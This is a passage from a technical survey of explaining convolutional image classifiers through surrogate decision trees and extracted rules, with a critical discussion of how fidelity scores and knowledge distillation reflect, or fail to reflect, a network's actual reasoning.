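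The λ = 33 tree has exactly one leaf per class and seems to group the classes by background. Vehicles often seen on roads are close to aircraft in the tree, while ships share a branch with killer whales, coral reefs and bald eagles. Goldfish, which appear in bowls in the training images, have their own branch. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road. This is a useful hypothesis, but the grouping alone does not show that the network relies on the background.

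### Small groups of activations

A fair objection to any surrogate is that people end up interpreting it instead of the network. Hada and colleagues therefore test what they learn from the tree on the original dense layers. They first set to zero every activation that the tree doesn't use. The remaining 17% are enough for the network to classify about as well as before on this task.

They also used the tree to choose activations that force a particular answer. After a ReLU no activation is negative, and the constants b in these trees are close to zero. Setting every activation with a positive weight to zero therefore makes w · z zero or negative, which sends every image left. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and activations of 3 and 1, the sum is 5 and the image goes right. Setting the first activation to zero makes the sum −1, and the image goes left. Doing this at each node on a path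 directs every image to the same leaf.

When Hada and colleagues applied these masks to the real network, it assigned nearly all images to the chosen class, whichever of the 16 classes they chose. A mask depended critically on about 200 of the 8,192 activations. Masks meant to stop the network from ever choosing a class worked less consistently. Forcing the network to choose a class also gives limited evidence about its normal behaviour, because the masks create combinations of activations that may never occur with photographs.

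Another experiment supports the idea that small groups matter. Hada and colleagues mixed all the activations with a rotation that preserves their information. Without a penalty on the weights, the tree was as accurate as before, but when they forced it to use few of the mixed features, the error rose to 11.3%. The original activations therefore suit sparse trees better than arbitrary directions do. Bau and colleagues similarly found that single filters are easier to name than arbitrary directions.

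Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, examined more closely which activations each decision needs. They trained the tree on the network's predictions and adjusted the penalty at each node according to how many images reach it. The standard penalty leaves the root with far more weights than the nodes below it, and the adjustment lets the user distribute them more evenly.

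On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the best tree had 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's. It had 1,298 non-zero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the dense layers. The tree used 32 of the 400 activations to separate sneakers from bags, but 193 to separate coats from shirts. The second decision may be faithful to the network, but a person cannot follow a sum of 193 terms.

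Because each activation depends on a known area of the image, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán could also map which parts of the image a node uses. The node for sneakers and bags relies mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has empty space. When they drew the missing corner on an oddly shaped bag that the network had classified as a shoe, both the network and the tree classified it correctly. This is only one image, but the edit tests the explanation on the network itself, with a change that a person can see and understand.

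### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, build a tree from the network's final layer instead of fitting one to its activations. That layer has one list of weights per class, and multiplying it by the activations gives the class score. A neural-backed decision tree, or NBDT, arranges these lists in a hierarchy:

1. Make each class a leaf, with its weights from the final layer.
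2. Repeatedly join the classes or groups of classes with the most similar weights, until only the root remains.
3. Give each inner node the average of the weights of all the classes below it.
4. For a new image, compute a score for every node and convert the scores of each node's children into probabilities.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and choose the class with the highest product.

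Suppose the class scores are 5 for dog, 0 for cat, 3.1 for plane and 2.9 for ship. The animal node then has a score of 2.5 and the vehicle node 3, which gives vehicles a probability of 62%. A tree that followed only the more probable branch at each step would predict "plane". The NBDT instead multiplies the probabilities along each path. "Dog" is almost certain within the animal branch, so its product is 0.38, compared with 0.34 for "plane", and the NBDT predicts "dog", as the original network does.

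Because averaging weights is the same as averaging scores, the whole tree can be computed from the class scores (ignoring any constants in the final layer). A path such as "animal, then dog" therefore summarises how the network's scores are distributed over groups of similar classes, and contains no information about filters or parts of the image. It can still show whether the network was unsure about the general kind of object or only about the breed.

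Without further training, the tree often matches the network poorly, so Wan and colleagues add a loss that trains the network to make good decisions at the tree's inner nodes. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Original network | Tree without extra training | Tree with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
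| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

On CIFAR-100, the untrained tree can agree with the original network on at most 86% of the images, and on TinyImageNet on at most 81.4%. The extra training solves the accuracy problem but changes the weights, so an NBDT replaces the original network rather than explaining it. The replacement loses little accuracy, even on the full ImageNet, where an EfficientNet was 77.23% accurate and its NBDT 76.60%.

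The names of the inner nodes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Each node gets the most specific term that covers all its classes. This name can miss the reason for a grouping. For example, fish and boats may be grouped together because both appear in water, but WordNet has no noun for things found in water.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the paths help people find mistakes. Participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with NBDT paths and in 87 of 600 with heat maps and class probabilities. Random choice would give about 200, so the paths helped only slightly, and the heat maps seem to have misled people.

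In another survey, participants classified very blurred images with help from both models, which always disagreed. They sided with the NBDT in 52% of responses, although each model was right on only 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues present this as an improvement in trust, but it shows only that the paths were more persuasive, not that people relied on them wisely.

### When a tree is easy to extract

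None of these methods guarantees that it will find a small tree if the network contains one. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves such a guarantee for networks that internally compute a decision tree over d yes/no features, where each node tests one feature. Finding the tree from the network's outputs alone is NP-hard, so a fast method has to use the network's internals.

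The theorem's main assumption is that the network's activations encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly. For every path from the root, including paths that stop at an inner node, a weighted sum of the activations must equal 1 if the input satisfies all the conditions on the path and 0 otherwise. The weights must also not be too large.

The three-region network meets this condition. The tree from the previous section tests whether the face is visible and, if it is masked, whether the tail is visible. One of its paths is therefore "face masked and tail visible". When a (face) and b (tail) are each 0 for masked or 1 for visible, the network's ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if both are visible, so b − ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 on this path and 0 on the others. The other paths have similar formulas, if a, b and a constant count as activations.

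In the first phase, the algorithm uses linear probes to test which single conditions the network encodes. It extends only those by one more condition, tests the resulting combinations, and repeats. Boix-Adserà proves that a network with bounded activations and weights can encode only a limited number of such combinations, which keeps the search manageable. In the second phase, the algorithm assembles these combinations into the most faithful tree.

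If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and network, and the bounds on weights and activations. For other distributions, it can also grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. This is still fast for shallow trees, and it is faster than the best known method for learning a tree from random examples.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on ResNets that had learned random decision trees with 100 yes/no features. For trees of depth 5, the most thorough search recovered four of five perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs. That search tested about 540,000 combinations, or 0.02% of those possible. A much narrower search matched the trees on only 69% to 81% of inputs.

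These networks had learned small trees because their training data came from small trees. A CNN trained on photographs may not compute any small tree, and its inputs are pixel values rather than yes/no features. Image regions that are either visible or masked would fit the theorem better, but probes would still have to test whether the network encodes combinations such as "face masked and tail visible".

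## Rules extracted from a network

Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is a rule that predicts the leaf's class when an input meets every condition along the path. Rules can also come from sources other than trees, and a single rule can be informative even if nobody can describe the rest of the network.

A rule consists of conditions and a conclusion that applies when all the conditions hold. Rules can be combined in several ways. Each of the following describes the three-region example exactly, if a score of at least 4 counts as positive:

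- An unordered rule set contains rules that hold independently of each other. Here they are "face visible, so positive" and "tail visible, so positive", with negative as the default when neither applies. If two matching rules give different classes, the user needs some way to choose between them.
- In an ordered rule list, only the first matching rule counts. One such list is "if the face is visible, positive; otherwise, if the tail is masked, negative; otherwise, positive". The second line is wrong when read alone, because an image with the face visible and the tail masked is positive.
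- A logic program with exceptions states a default and defines the exceptions in separate rules. Here the default is "positive unless exception 1 applies", and exception 1 is "face masked and tail masked".

### Anchors

A linear explanation such as LIME's doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore proposed explaining a prediction with a rule that is sufficient for it. If f(x) is the class predicted for image x, and z is a randomly altered copy of x, a rule A has

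precision = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A),

coverage = P(z satisfies A).

The rule is an anchor if x satisfies it and its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which was 0.95 in the paper. Among several anchors, the one with the highest coverage is best. In the three-region example, with all eight masks equally likely, the values for the complete image are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
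| No conditions | 0.75 | 1 |
| Grass visible | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Face visible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tail visible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Face and grass visible | 1 | 0.25 |

"Face visible" and "tail visible" are equally good anchors, but the method returns only one. A reader who sees "face visible" can conclude that the face is enough for a positive result, but not that it is necessary.

A photograph with 60 regions has far too many possible rules to check, so the method searches step by step:

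1. Start with the rule that has no conditions.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition in every possible way. Drop any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far, since further conditions can only reduce it.
3. Run the network on random altered images that satisfy the remaining rules, and keep the ten rules with the highest estimated precision. Most of the samples go to the rules that are hardest to rank.
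4. If a rule's precision is above the threshold with high confidence and its coverage beats the best anchor so far, save it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain.

For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the regions named in the rule and covered the rest with another picture. In one example, the anchor for "beagle" in Inception V3 consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when the dog appeared to be underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. A heat map could have highlighted the same parts without showing how little the rest of the picture mattered. But the rule refers to regions of one photograph, so it cannot be applied to others, and its coverage is measured only on altered copies of that photograph.

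Anchors made people more precise than LIME did, but also more cautious. In one study, 26 students saw explanations and then predicted a model's answers to new cases, with the option of answering "I don't know". After one explanation, 93% to 100% of their predictions were correct with anchors, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% with LIME. For every 100 cases in a task about people's incomes, they made about 43 correct predictions and no wrong ones with anchors, and 61 correct and 28 wrong ones with LIME. Anchors are clearly better if a wrong prediction would do serious harm. None of the tasks involved classifying images.

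An anchor can also be too specific to be useful. For one income prediction that the model made with a probability of only 57%, the anchor had nine conditions, out of twelve features. It showed little except that almost any change to the input would alter the prediction.

### Turning filters on and off

Global rules for a CNN need conditions that mean the same thing in every image, and the network's filters can supply them. ERIC, the method of Townsend and colleagues, extracts such rules in five steps:

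1. Run every training image through the network and, for each filter in the last convolutional layer, add up the absolute values in its feature map.
2. Call the filter "on" for an image if this total exceeds the filter's average over all training images, and "off" otherwise.
3. Fit a decision tree to the on/off values, with the network's predictions as the targets.
4. Turn each path into a rule. If "A and B" and "A and not B" lead to the same class, merge them into a single rule with the condition A.
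5. Name each filter in the rules by looking at the ten images that activate it most.

Step 2, called binarisation, discards both the position and the exact strength of an activation. Suppose the face and tail filters in the three-region example count as on above 0.6. If both regions fade to 0.5, the image still scores at least 4, so it is positive. If both fade to 0.3, it scores at most 3.4, so it is negative. The two filters are off in each case, so no rule based on their on/off values can tell the images apart.

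Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on VGG-16 networks trained to distinguish three kinds of road scene. They used all ten combinations of three classes out of five, and the cost in accuracy varied greatly:

| Classes | Network's test accuracy | Rules' test accuracy | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 |
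| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 |

In the last case, the rules can agree with the network on at most 78.7% of the test images. The nearly equal accuracies in the first case do not prove that the rules and the network agree closely.

When rules were extracted for several layers at once, accuracy fell with each added layer because more filters had to be binarised. The number of conditions also grew exponentially.

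One of the 25 rules for desert roads, forest roads and streets is:

crowd and not grass → street

The rule would be a poor definition of a street, but it works because the network only had to distinguish streets from forest and desert roads, where crowds are rare. It could also explain one of the network's mistakes. Both the network and the rule classified a forest scene with people and no grass as a street. Adding grass to the picture, or removing the people, would test whether that explanation is right.

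The filter names are the weakest part of these rules. Another rule predicts a desert road if there is grass but no tree trunks, no treetops and no "TreesMisc". Townsend and colleagues used the name "TreesMisc" because they had no better one for a filter whose top images had little in common except something in the centre, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood. Reading the rule as "grass but no trees" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The rule's accuracy is not evidence that the names are right, because it makes the same predictions whatever the filters are called.

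### Fewer filters, and rules with exceptions

Rules are shorter if each class depends on only a few filters. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi) changes the network's training to encourage this. For each class, the K filters with the highest accumulated activation become its "elite", and training penalises activity in all the others. The penalty on a filter is its activation multiplied by a weight, which is its accumulated activation divided by that of the weakest elite filter. If K is 2 and four filters have accumulated activations of 10, 8, 6 and 1 on images of streets, the first two are the elite. The others get weights of 6/8 = 0.75 and 1/8 = 0.125, so for the same activation, the penalty is larger for filters closer to joining the elite.

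The rules for three kinds of road scene then used 12 filters instead of 44, and their fidelity rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. The network itself became slightly more accurate. On six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.7% to 72.7%, so the rules still did not match more than a quarter of the network's answers.

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) replaced ERIC's decision tree with an algorithm that learns a logic program with exceptions. The algorithm adds conditions to a rule until the rule matches many images of a class and few others. If the rule still matches too many images from outside the class, the algorithm swaps the roles of the two groups and learns an exception that describes the unwanted images. A rule might be "the image is a bathroom if the bathtub filter is on, the bed filter is off and exception 1 does not apply". The rules form an ordered list, with the most widely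 applicable first.

NeSyFOLD also changes the threshold from the filter's mean, which ERIC uses, to 0.6 times the mean plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. It names filters automatically by their overlap with labelled objects, and a filter's label can combine several concepts if their scores are close. Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by looking at the highlighted part of an image and accepting a label if any one of its concepts was visible. Longer labels did better, but they are more likely to pass regardless of what the filter detects.

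The table compares three versions on photographs of rooms and on German traffic signs. Each cell gives fidelity, accuracy and size, where size is the total number of conditions in all the rules.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 93%, 92%, 28 | 93%, 92%, 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 82%, 81%, 118 | 85%, 84%, 49 | 87%, 86%, 16 |
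| 5 rooms | 85% | 65%, 63%, 171 | 67%, 64%, 131 | 70%, 67%, 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 39%, 36%, 208 | 46%, 42%, 131 | 49%, 44%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

The rules became much shorter, but their fidelity improved only a little on the rooms. With ten classes of room, even the best version disagreed with the network on about half of the images. The rules did much better on 43 classes of traffic sign, so the number of classes is not the only cause. An office and a home office contain similar objects, while traffic signs have sharp edges and fixed designs. The network was also least accurate on the ten rooms, and Padalkar and colleagues fitted the rules for those rooms only to the tenth of the training images on which the network was most confident.

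### Filters trained to be on or off

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, attribute the loss of accuracy to binarising filters that were never trained for it. The original dense layers use the exact strength of each activation, so the network has no reason to produce values that are clearly on or off. Their solution is to give it one during training. First they assign K filters to each class. For every training image, a filter's target is 1 if it belongs to the image's class and 0 otherwise. The filter's value is

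s = 1 / (1 + e^−(n − θ)),

where n is the overall strength of its feature map and θ is its threshold. An additional loss, −log s for a target of 1 and −log(1 − s) for a target of 0, pushes s towards the target. A filter exactly at its threshold has s = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for either target. If its strength rises to 2 above the threshold, s is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 for a target of 1 but 2.13 for a target of 0. After training, most values are close to 0 or 1, so rounding them loses less information.

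In the best version, the rules averaged 87% accuracy over seven sets of classes, compared with 78% for NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, and were 53% smaller. The average gap to the network's own accuracy narrowed from 12 percentage points to 3, but the gap varied widely between sets. The rules were slightly more accurate than the network on the four sets with two or three classes, but 10 points less accurate on five rooms (75% against 85%) and 8 points less accurate on ten rooms (61% against 69%).

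These results support the explanation, but the new loss both makes the filters nearly binary and turns them into detectors for whole classes. The best version assigned filters to classes at random before training, which worked better than choosing the filters that already responded most strongly. When Padalkar and colleagues removed the ordinary classification loss in another version, the network's final layers did no better than guessing, but the extracted rules were 79% accurate on average.

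The filters therefore do much of the classification, and the best rule set for three types of room has only about seven conditions. A rule that amounts to "if the bathroom filter is on, the room is a bathroom" is short and faithful, but someone still has to find out what the filter responds to, which in the examples shown was toilets and sinks.

### A suspicious rule for chest X-rays

Short rules can make a network's reliance on a shortcut easier to notice. *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) combined ERIC with Elite BackProp and allowed at most three conditions per rule. Average fidelity was 97.9% for a network that detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and 99.7% for one that detected COVID-19. These figures are much higher than those for rooms, but each task had only two classes and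 a small validation set (80 images for pleural effusion).

Ngan and colleagues named each filter by averaging its feature maps over the ten images that activated it most, then grouping the averages by anatomical region. Averaging works because the lungs and heart are in roughly the same place on every X-ray. About two thirds of the filters for pleural effusion did not fit any region. One rule for COVID-19 used a filter that fit no region, which on closer inspection seemed to respond to how grey the image was.

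There is no medical reason to treat greyness as a sign of COVID-19, but the network could plausibly have used it as a shortcut because the COVID-19 scans and the healthy ones came from different collections. Ngan and colleagues knew of this risk when they combined the data.

Another of their experiments weakens the conclusion that the network depended on this filter. When they set the outputs of the whole unexplained group to zero, the COVID-19 network's accuracy barely changed. Other filters may also carry information about greyness, so this result does not rule out that the network relies on it. Changing the brightness of the X-rays and running the network again would be a more direct test.

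### Rules about patches

Conditions can also refer to small patches of the image, so they need not name filters. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues first train a small network to predict an image's class from a single patch and its position. A second, larger network takes these predictions and the whole image as input. The rules explain the second network, with conditions such as "the patch at this position has at least a 68% probability of belonging to a 0" or "this pixel is darker than 0.11".

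Such rules can show how the model separates similar classes. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like part of a 9. An 8 could also satisfy those conditions, so the rule also requires a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an 8. The conditions are harder to understand for colour photographs. One rule for trucks includes the probability that a patch belongs to a frog, probably because of colour.

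The method generates a rule for every training image. Each rule always agrees with the network on the training set. The method then keeps enough rules to cover all the images.

| Dataset | Rules | Training images per rule | Test images without a matching rule | Reported fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,825 | 473 | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| FER2013 (happy or not) | 7,277 | 23 | 16.0% | 91.5% |
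| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 22,233 | 6 | 24.4% | 76.6% |

The reported fidelity counts every image without a matching rule as agreement. Leaving those images out lowers fidelity on CIFAR-10 to (76.6 − 24.4) / (100 − 24.4) = 69% but hardly changes it on MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 22,233 rules for 50,000 training images, so they are closer to a list of individual cases than to a general description. A person can still read the three or four conditions of the rule that matches a particular image.

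### Exact rules for small networks

Perfect fidelity is possible if the network is small and its inputs have only a few possible values. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) starts with the first layer and works out which combinations of input values turn each ReLU on. For each combination, the neuron's output is a linear formula in the inputs. The algorithm combines these formulas using the next layer's weights, splits the combinations further where necessary, and continues to the output. In the paper's introductory example, a network with two hidden neurons classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The algorithm extracts two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

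The method was tested on four tasks with six to nine features, using networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. The full rule lists were long, so shorter ones were also made from the rules that matched at least one training example.

| Task | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity on the network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
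| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have a fidelity of 100% by construction. On the cars task, dropping only 19 rules left overall fidelity above 94% but reduced it to 54% on the test examples that the network got wrong. A simplified version of TREPAN had 38.5% fidelity on those same examples. Mistakes often occur on unusual combinations of inputs, and a method that relies on the training examples has little information about those combinations.

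An exact list of rules for an image classifier is infeasible, like the exact tree, because it would have far too many cases. A network with just nine neurons and nine features already produced 12,802 rules.

### How many rules a person can follow

Most of these studies measure how hard a rule set is to understand by counting its rules or conditions. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested this with online participants. The rules concerned the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a given one, or decide whether changing one input would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

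The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Larger ones were harder to use, but adding intermediate concepts, which are combinations of conditions that other rules build on, had a greater effect. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had the smallest effect. The three factors ranked in the same order in all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

These results support using size as a rough measure, but not as the only one. NeSyFOLD's exceptions are intermediate concepts, because a reader has to look up "exception 1" in another rule before applying the first. Counting conditions may therefore underestimate how hard NeSyFOLD's programs are to follow compared with ERIC's plain rules. The experiment also stopped at 10 lines, far fewer than most rule sets extracted from CNNs contain.

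The participants also had the advantage of conditions written in ordinary words, such as "sore throat", whereas someone reading ERIC's rule for desert roads first has to decide what "TreesMisc" means.

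## What fidelity measures and what it leaves out

Nearly every tree and rule set in the last three sections came with a fidelity score, or with accuracy figures that limit the possible fidelity to a range. A surrogate with 97% fidelity gives the same class as the network for 97 of every 100 test images. How much a user learns from that number depends on the images and on how well a much simpler model would have scored.

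Take 1,000 scans, of which the network calls 950 healthy and 50 ill. A "surrogate" that answers "healthy" every time, without looking at the scan, has a fidelity of 95%. A surrogate with 97% disagrees with the network on 30 scans instead of 50, so it closes 40% of the gap between that empty answer and perfect agreement. Those 30 scans could all be ones that the network called ill, or all ones that it called healthy:

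| Surrogate | Fidelity | Agreement on 50 "ill" scans | Agreement on 950 "healthy" scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 95% | 0 | 950 |
| Misses many "ill" scans | 97% | 20 | 950 |
| Raises false alarms | 97% | 50 | 920 |

The second surrogate misses most of the scans the network calls ill, so it is of little use for explaining those calls, whereas the third labels all of them ill too. Averaging the agreement rates for the two classes shows this difference, giving 70% for the second surrogate, 98% for the third and only 50% for the constant answer. However, the second surrogate's 40% agreement on scans the network calls ill is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, because there are so few of these scans.

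### The choices behind a score

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, turns the comparison with a simpler answer into a formula. If D(g, f) is the average squared difference between the outputs of surrogate g and network f, and r is a reference model, the surrogate's skill is

1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

Skill is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than the reference, and negative for a worse one. R² is skill with the network's mean score as the reference. For the scans, if the classes are written as 0 and 1, each disagreement counts as 1, so the skill is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4.

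The fidelity score also depends on the region of inputs where it is measured. To show this, Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane and picked 50 locations where its predicted probability was close to one half. Burger then fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to the network's outputs at random points around each location. The table gives the surrogates' results on new points from the same neighbourhoods, with the network's average probability as the reference.

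| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of points, so distant points dominate it. Close to the point the surrogate is meant to explain, the disagreement is twice as large. The study deliberately chose hard locations and used only synthetic and tabular data, so the effect may differ in size for images. But LIME has the same weakness on photographs, because hardly any of its samples are close to the original image.

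Fidelity also depends on whether we compare classes or scores and how we measure errors in the scores, so the same surrogate can have several correct fidelity values. In the first section's example, the network gave four images the scores 6, 4, 2 and 0 and the surrogate gave them 5, 4, 2 and 1, for a class fidelity of 100% and an R² of 0.9. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* instead divides each error by the larger of the two scores and subtracts the average from 1. This gives 0.71, because an error of 1 counts as 100% when the network's score is 0.

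A surrogate with high average fidelity can also do badly on a particular group of inputs. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race in four tabular datasets on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Balancing or reweighting the groups when fitting the surrogates reduced these gaps but did not eliminate them.

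Even a surrogate with equal fidelity for two groups can misstate how differently a network treats them. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference between the groups' average predictions by the difference between its average signed errors on each group. Suppose a network labels 30% of the scans from each of two hospitals "ill", and a surrogate has 95% fidelity at both. If the surrogate's errors are all extra "ill" labels at the first hospital and all missed ones at the second, it labels 35% of the first hospital's scans "ill" and 25% of the second's. The surrogate then shows a difference of 10 percentage points that is absent from the network's predictions.

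### What made the network better

A surrogate that follows the network closely may still lose the predictive accuracy that was the reason for using a network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared three models on medical insurance costs. A small network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and an ordinary linear model reached 0.78. A linear surrogate reproduced the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the true costs, which made it a worse predictor than the ordinary linear model.

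Part of this result is unavoidable, because no linear surrogate, however faithful to the network, can beat the best linear model on the data used for fitting. The network's advantage over that model must therefore come from behaviour that the surrogate leaves out. This behaviour accounts for only 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it may be the only part that justified training a network.

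Eshbaugh also found that fidelity can stay the same even when the surrogate goes from less accurate than the network to more accurate. In a second experiment, on California house prices, both models were trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both for those homes and for homes in the richest tenth. Its typical error was larger than the network's on the first group (0.72 against 0.52) but smaller on the second (0.84 against 0.93).

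Whether a surrogate should repeat the network's mistakes depends on its purpose. Someone looking for the causes of those mistakes wants a surrogate that repeats them. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives the limiting case, in which a perfect copy has the same error as the model it copies. High fidelity is therefore not evidence that the network is right.

### Networks that fail to copy networks

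A surrogate's simplicity can lower its fidelity, since a short tree cannot compute everything a CNN can, but it is not the only cause of low fidelity. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by training networks to imitate other networks. In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, so the teacher's own weights would have made it a perfect copy.

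With LeNet-5 on handwritten digits, distillation worked as expected. Given enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of the test set. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added generated images to the training data. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, agreement was 85.5%. Some students were slightly more accurate than their teachers, so their predictions must have differed from their teachers' on some images.

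The main obstacle to high fidelity was training. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and training it almost 17 times as long raised this to just 83%. Stanton and colleagues then initialised students with a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the mixture, the student reached nearly 100% agreement. At 25% or less, it settled on a different and worse solution. A surrogate tree may likewise have low fidelity because the search missed a better tree of the same size.

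The study also included a control that work on surrogates usually lacks. A teacher often agreed with a student trained to imitate a different, independently trained teacher nearly as much as with its own student. Two accurate classifiers agree on most images because both are right. If one is right on 75% of images and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%.

Results in *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) show how much the choice of baseline matters. The teacher was a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained only on the true labels agreed with it on 76.8% of the test images, and one distilled from it agreed on 81.2%. That is excellent compared with a constant answer, which would match the teacher on very few images in a task with 1,000 classes. But distillation closed only 19% of the gap between the ordinary ResNet-18 and full agreement.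 The comparison with the ordinary ResNet-18 is more useful for judging a surrogate, because it shows how much the surrogate learned from the network beyond what it could have learned from the data. The students in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also always fell short of full agreement.

### The same answers for different reasons

In the three-region example, the tree that starts with the face and the tree that starts with the tail both match the network's outputs, so they are equally faithful. But the first tree classifies the complete photograph as positive because the face is visible, and the second because the tail is. The network adds a and b and applies a ReLU to the sum, so it doesn't check one before the other.

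Other surrogates agree with the network only on ordinary data. If every dog photograph shows both face and tail, and every other photograph shows neither, a tree that checks only for the face has a fidelity of 100%, as does a tree that checks only for the tail. When the face is masked, the first tree switches to "negative" while the network still outputs "positive". Each tree agrees with the network on six of the eight masked images.

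Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, note that if two features always change together, a surrogate that uses the wrong one still has perfect fidelity. They also found that, for a five-layer network that predicted which defendants would reoffend on bail, the fidelity of a set of LIME explanations fell from 0.79 in the state that supplied the data to 0.64 in another state.

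Their remedy is to fit the surrogate to the worst case. With B for the black box, E for the surrogate and ℓ for the error, they choose the E that minimises the average over the data of

max ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)),

where the maximum is over a set of small changes δ to the input x. The best version had a fidelity of 0.82 in the first state and 0.77 in the second. The method also provides a limited guarantee about reasons. If the average worst-case error is at most ε, then a permitted change to any single feature moves the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average, because each model's output before and after the change is within ε of the other's. For photographs, small changes to pixels would not be enough. The set would have to include changes such as removing the tail or replacing the grass.

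Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested such a change on CNNs. Their teacher was a network from their earlier work, trained to tell land birds from waterbirds using the bird instead of the background. In the photographs used for distillation, the background also indicated the type of bird. On new photographs with the backgrounds swapped, students of four different designs agreed with the teacher on only 55.5% to 59% of images, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training the students to also produce Grad-CAM maps similar to the teacher's raised agreement to between 64% and 69%. The maps evidently contained information about the basis for the teacher's classifications that its outputs on the original photographs did not.

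Choosing the most faithful surrogate may also not settle which feature matters most, because two surrogates of the same type can be equally faithful yet rank different features first. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure, with several ways of sampling the data, to explain 250 of a random forest's predictions of people's incomes. Shuffling the values of some or all features changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, and merely drawing a new sample changed it in 8%. Yet the surrogates' average squared difference from the forest's predictions on nearby real records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

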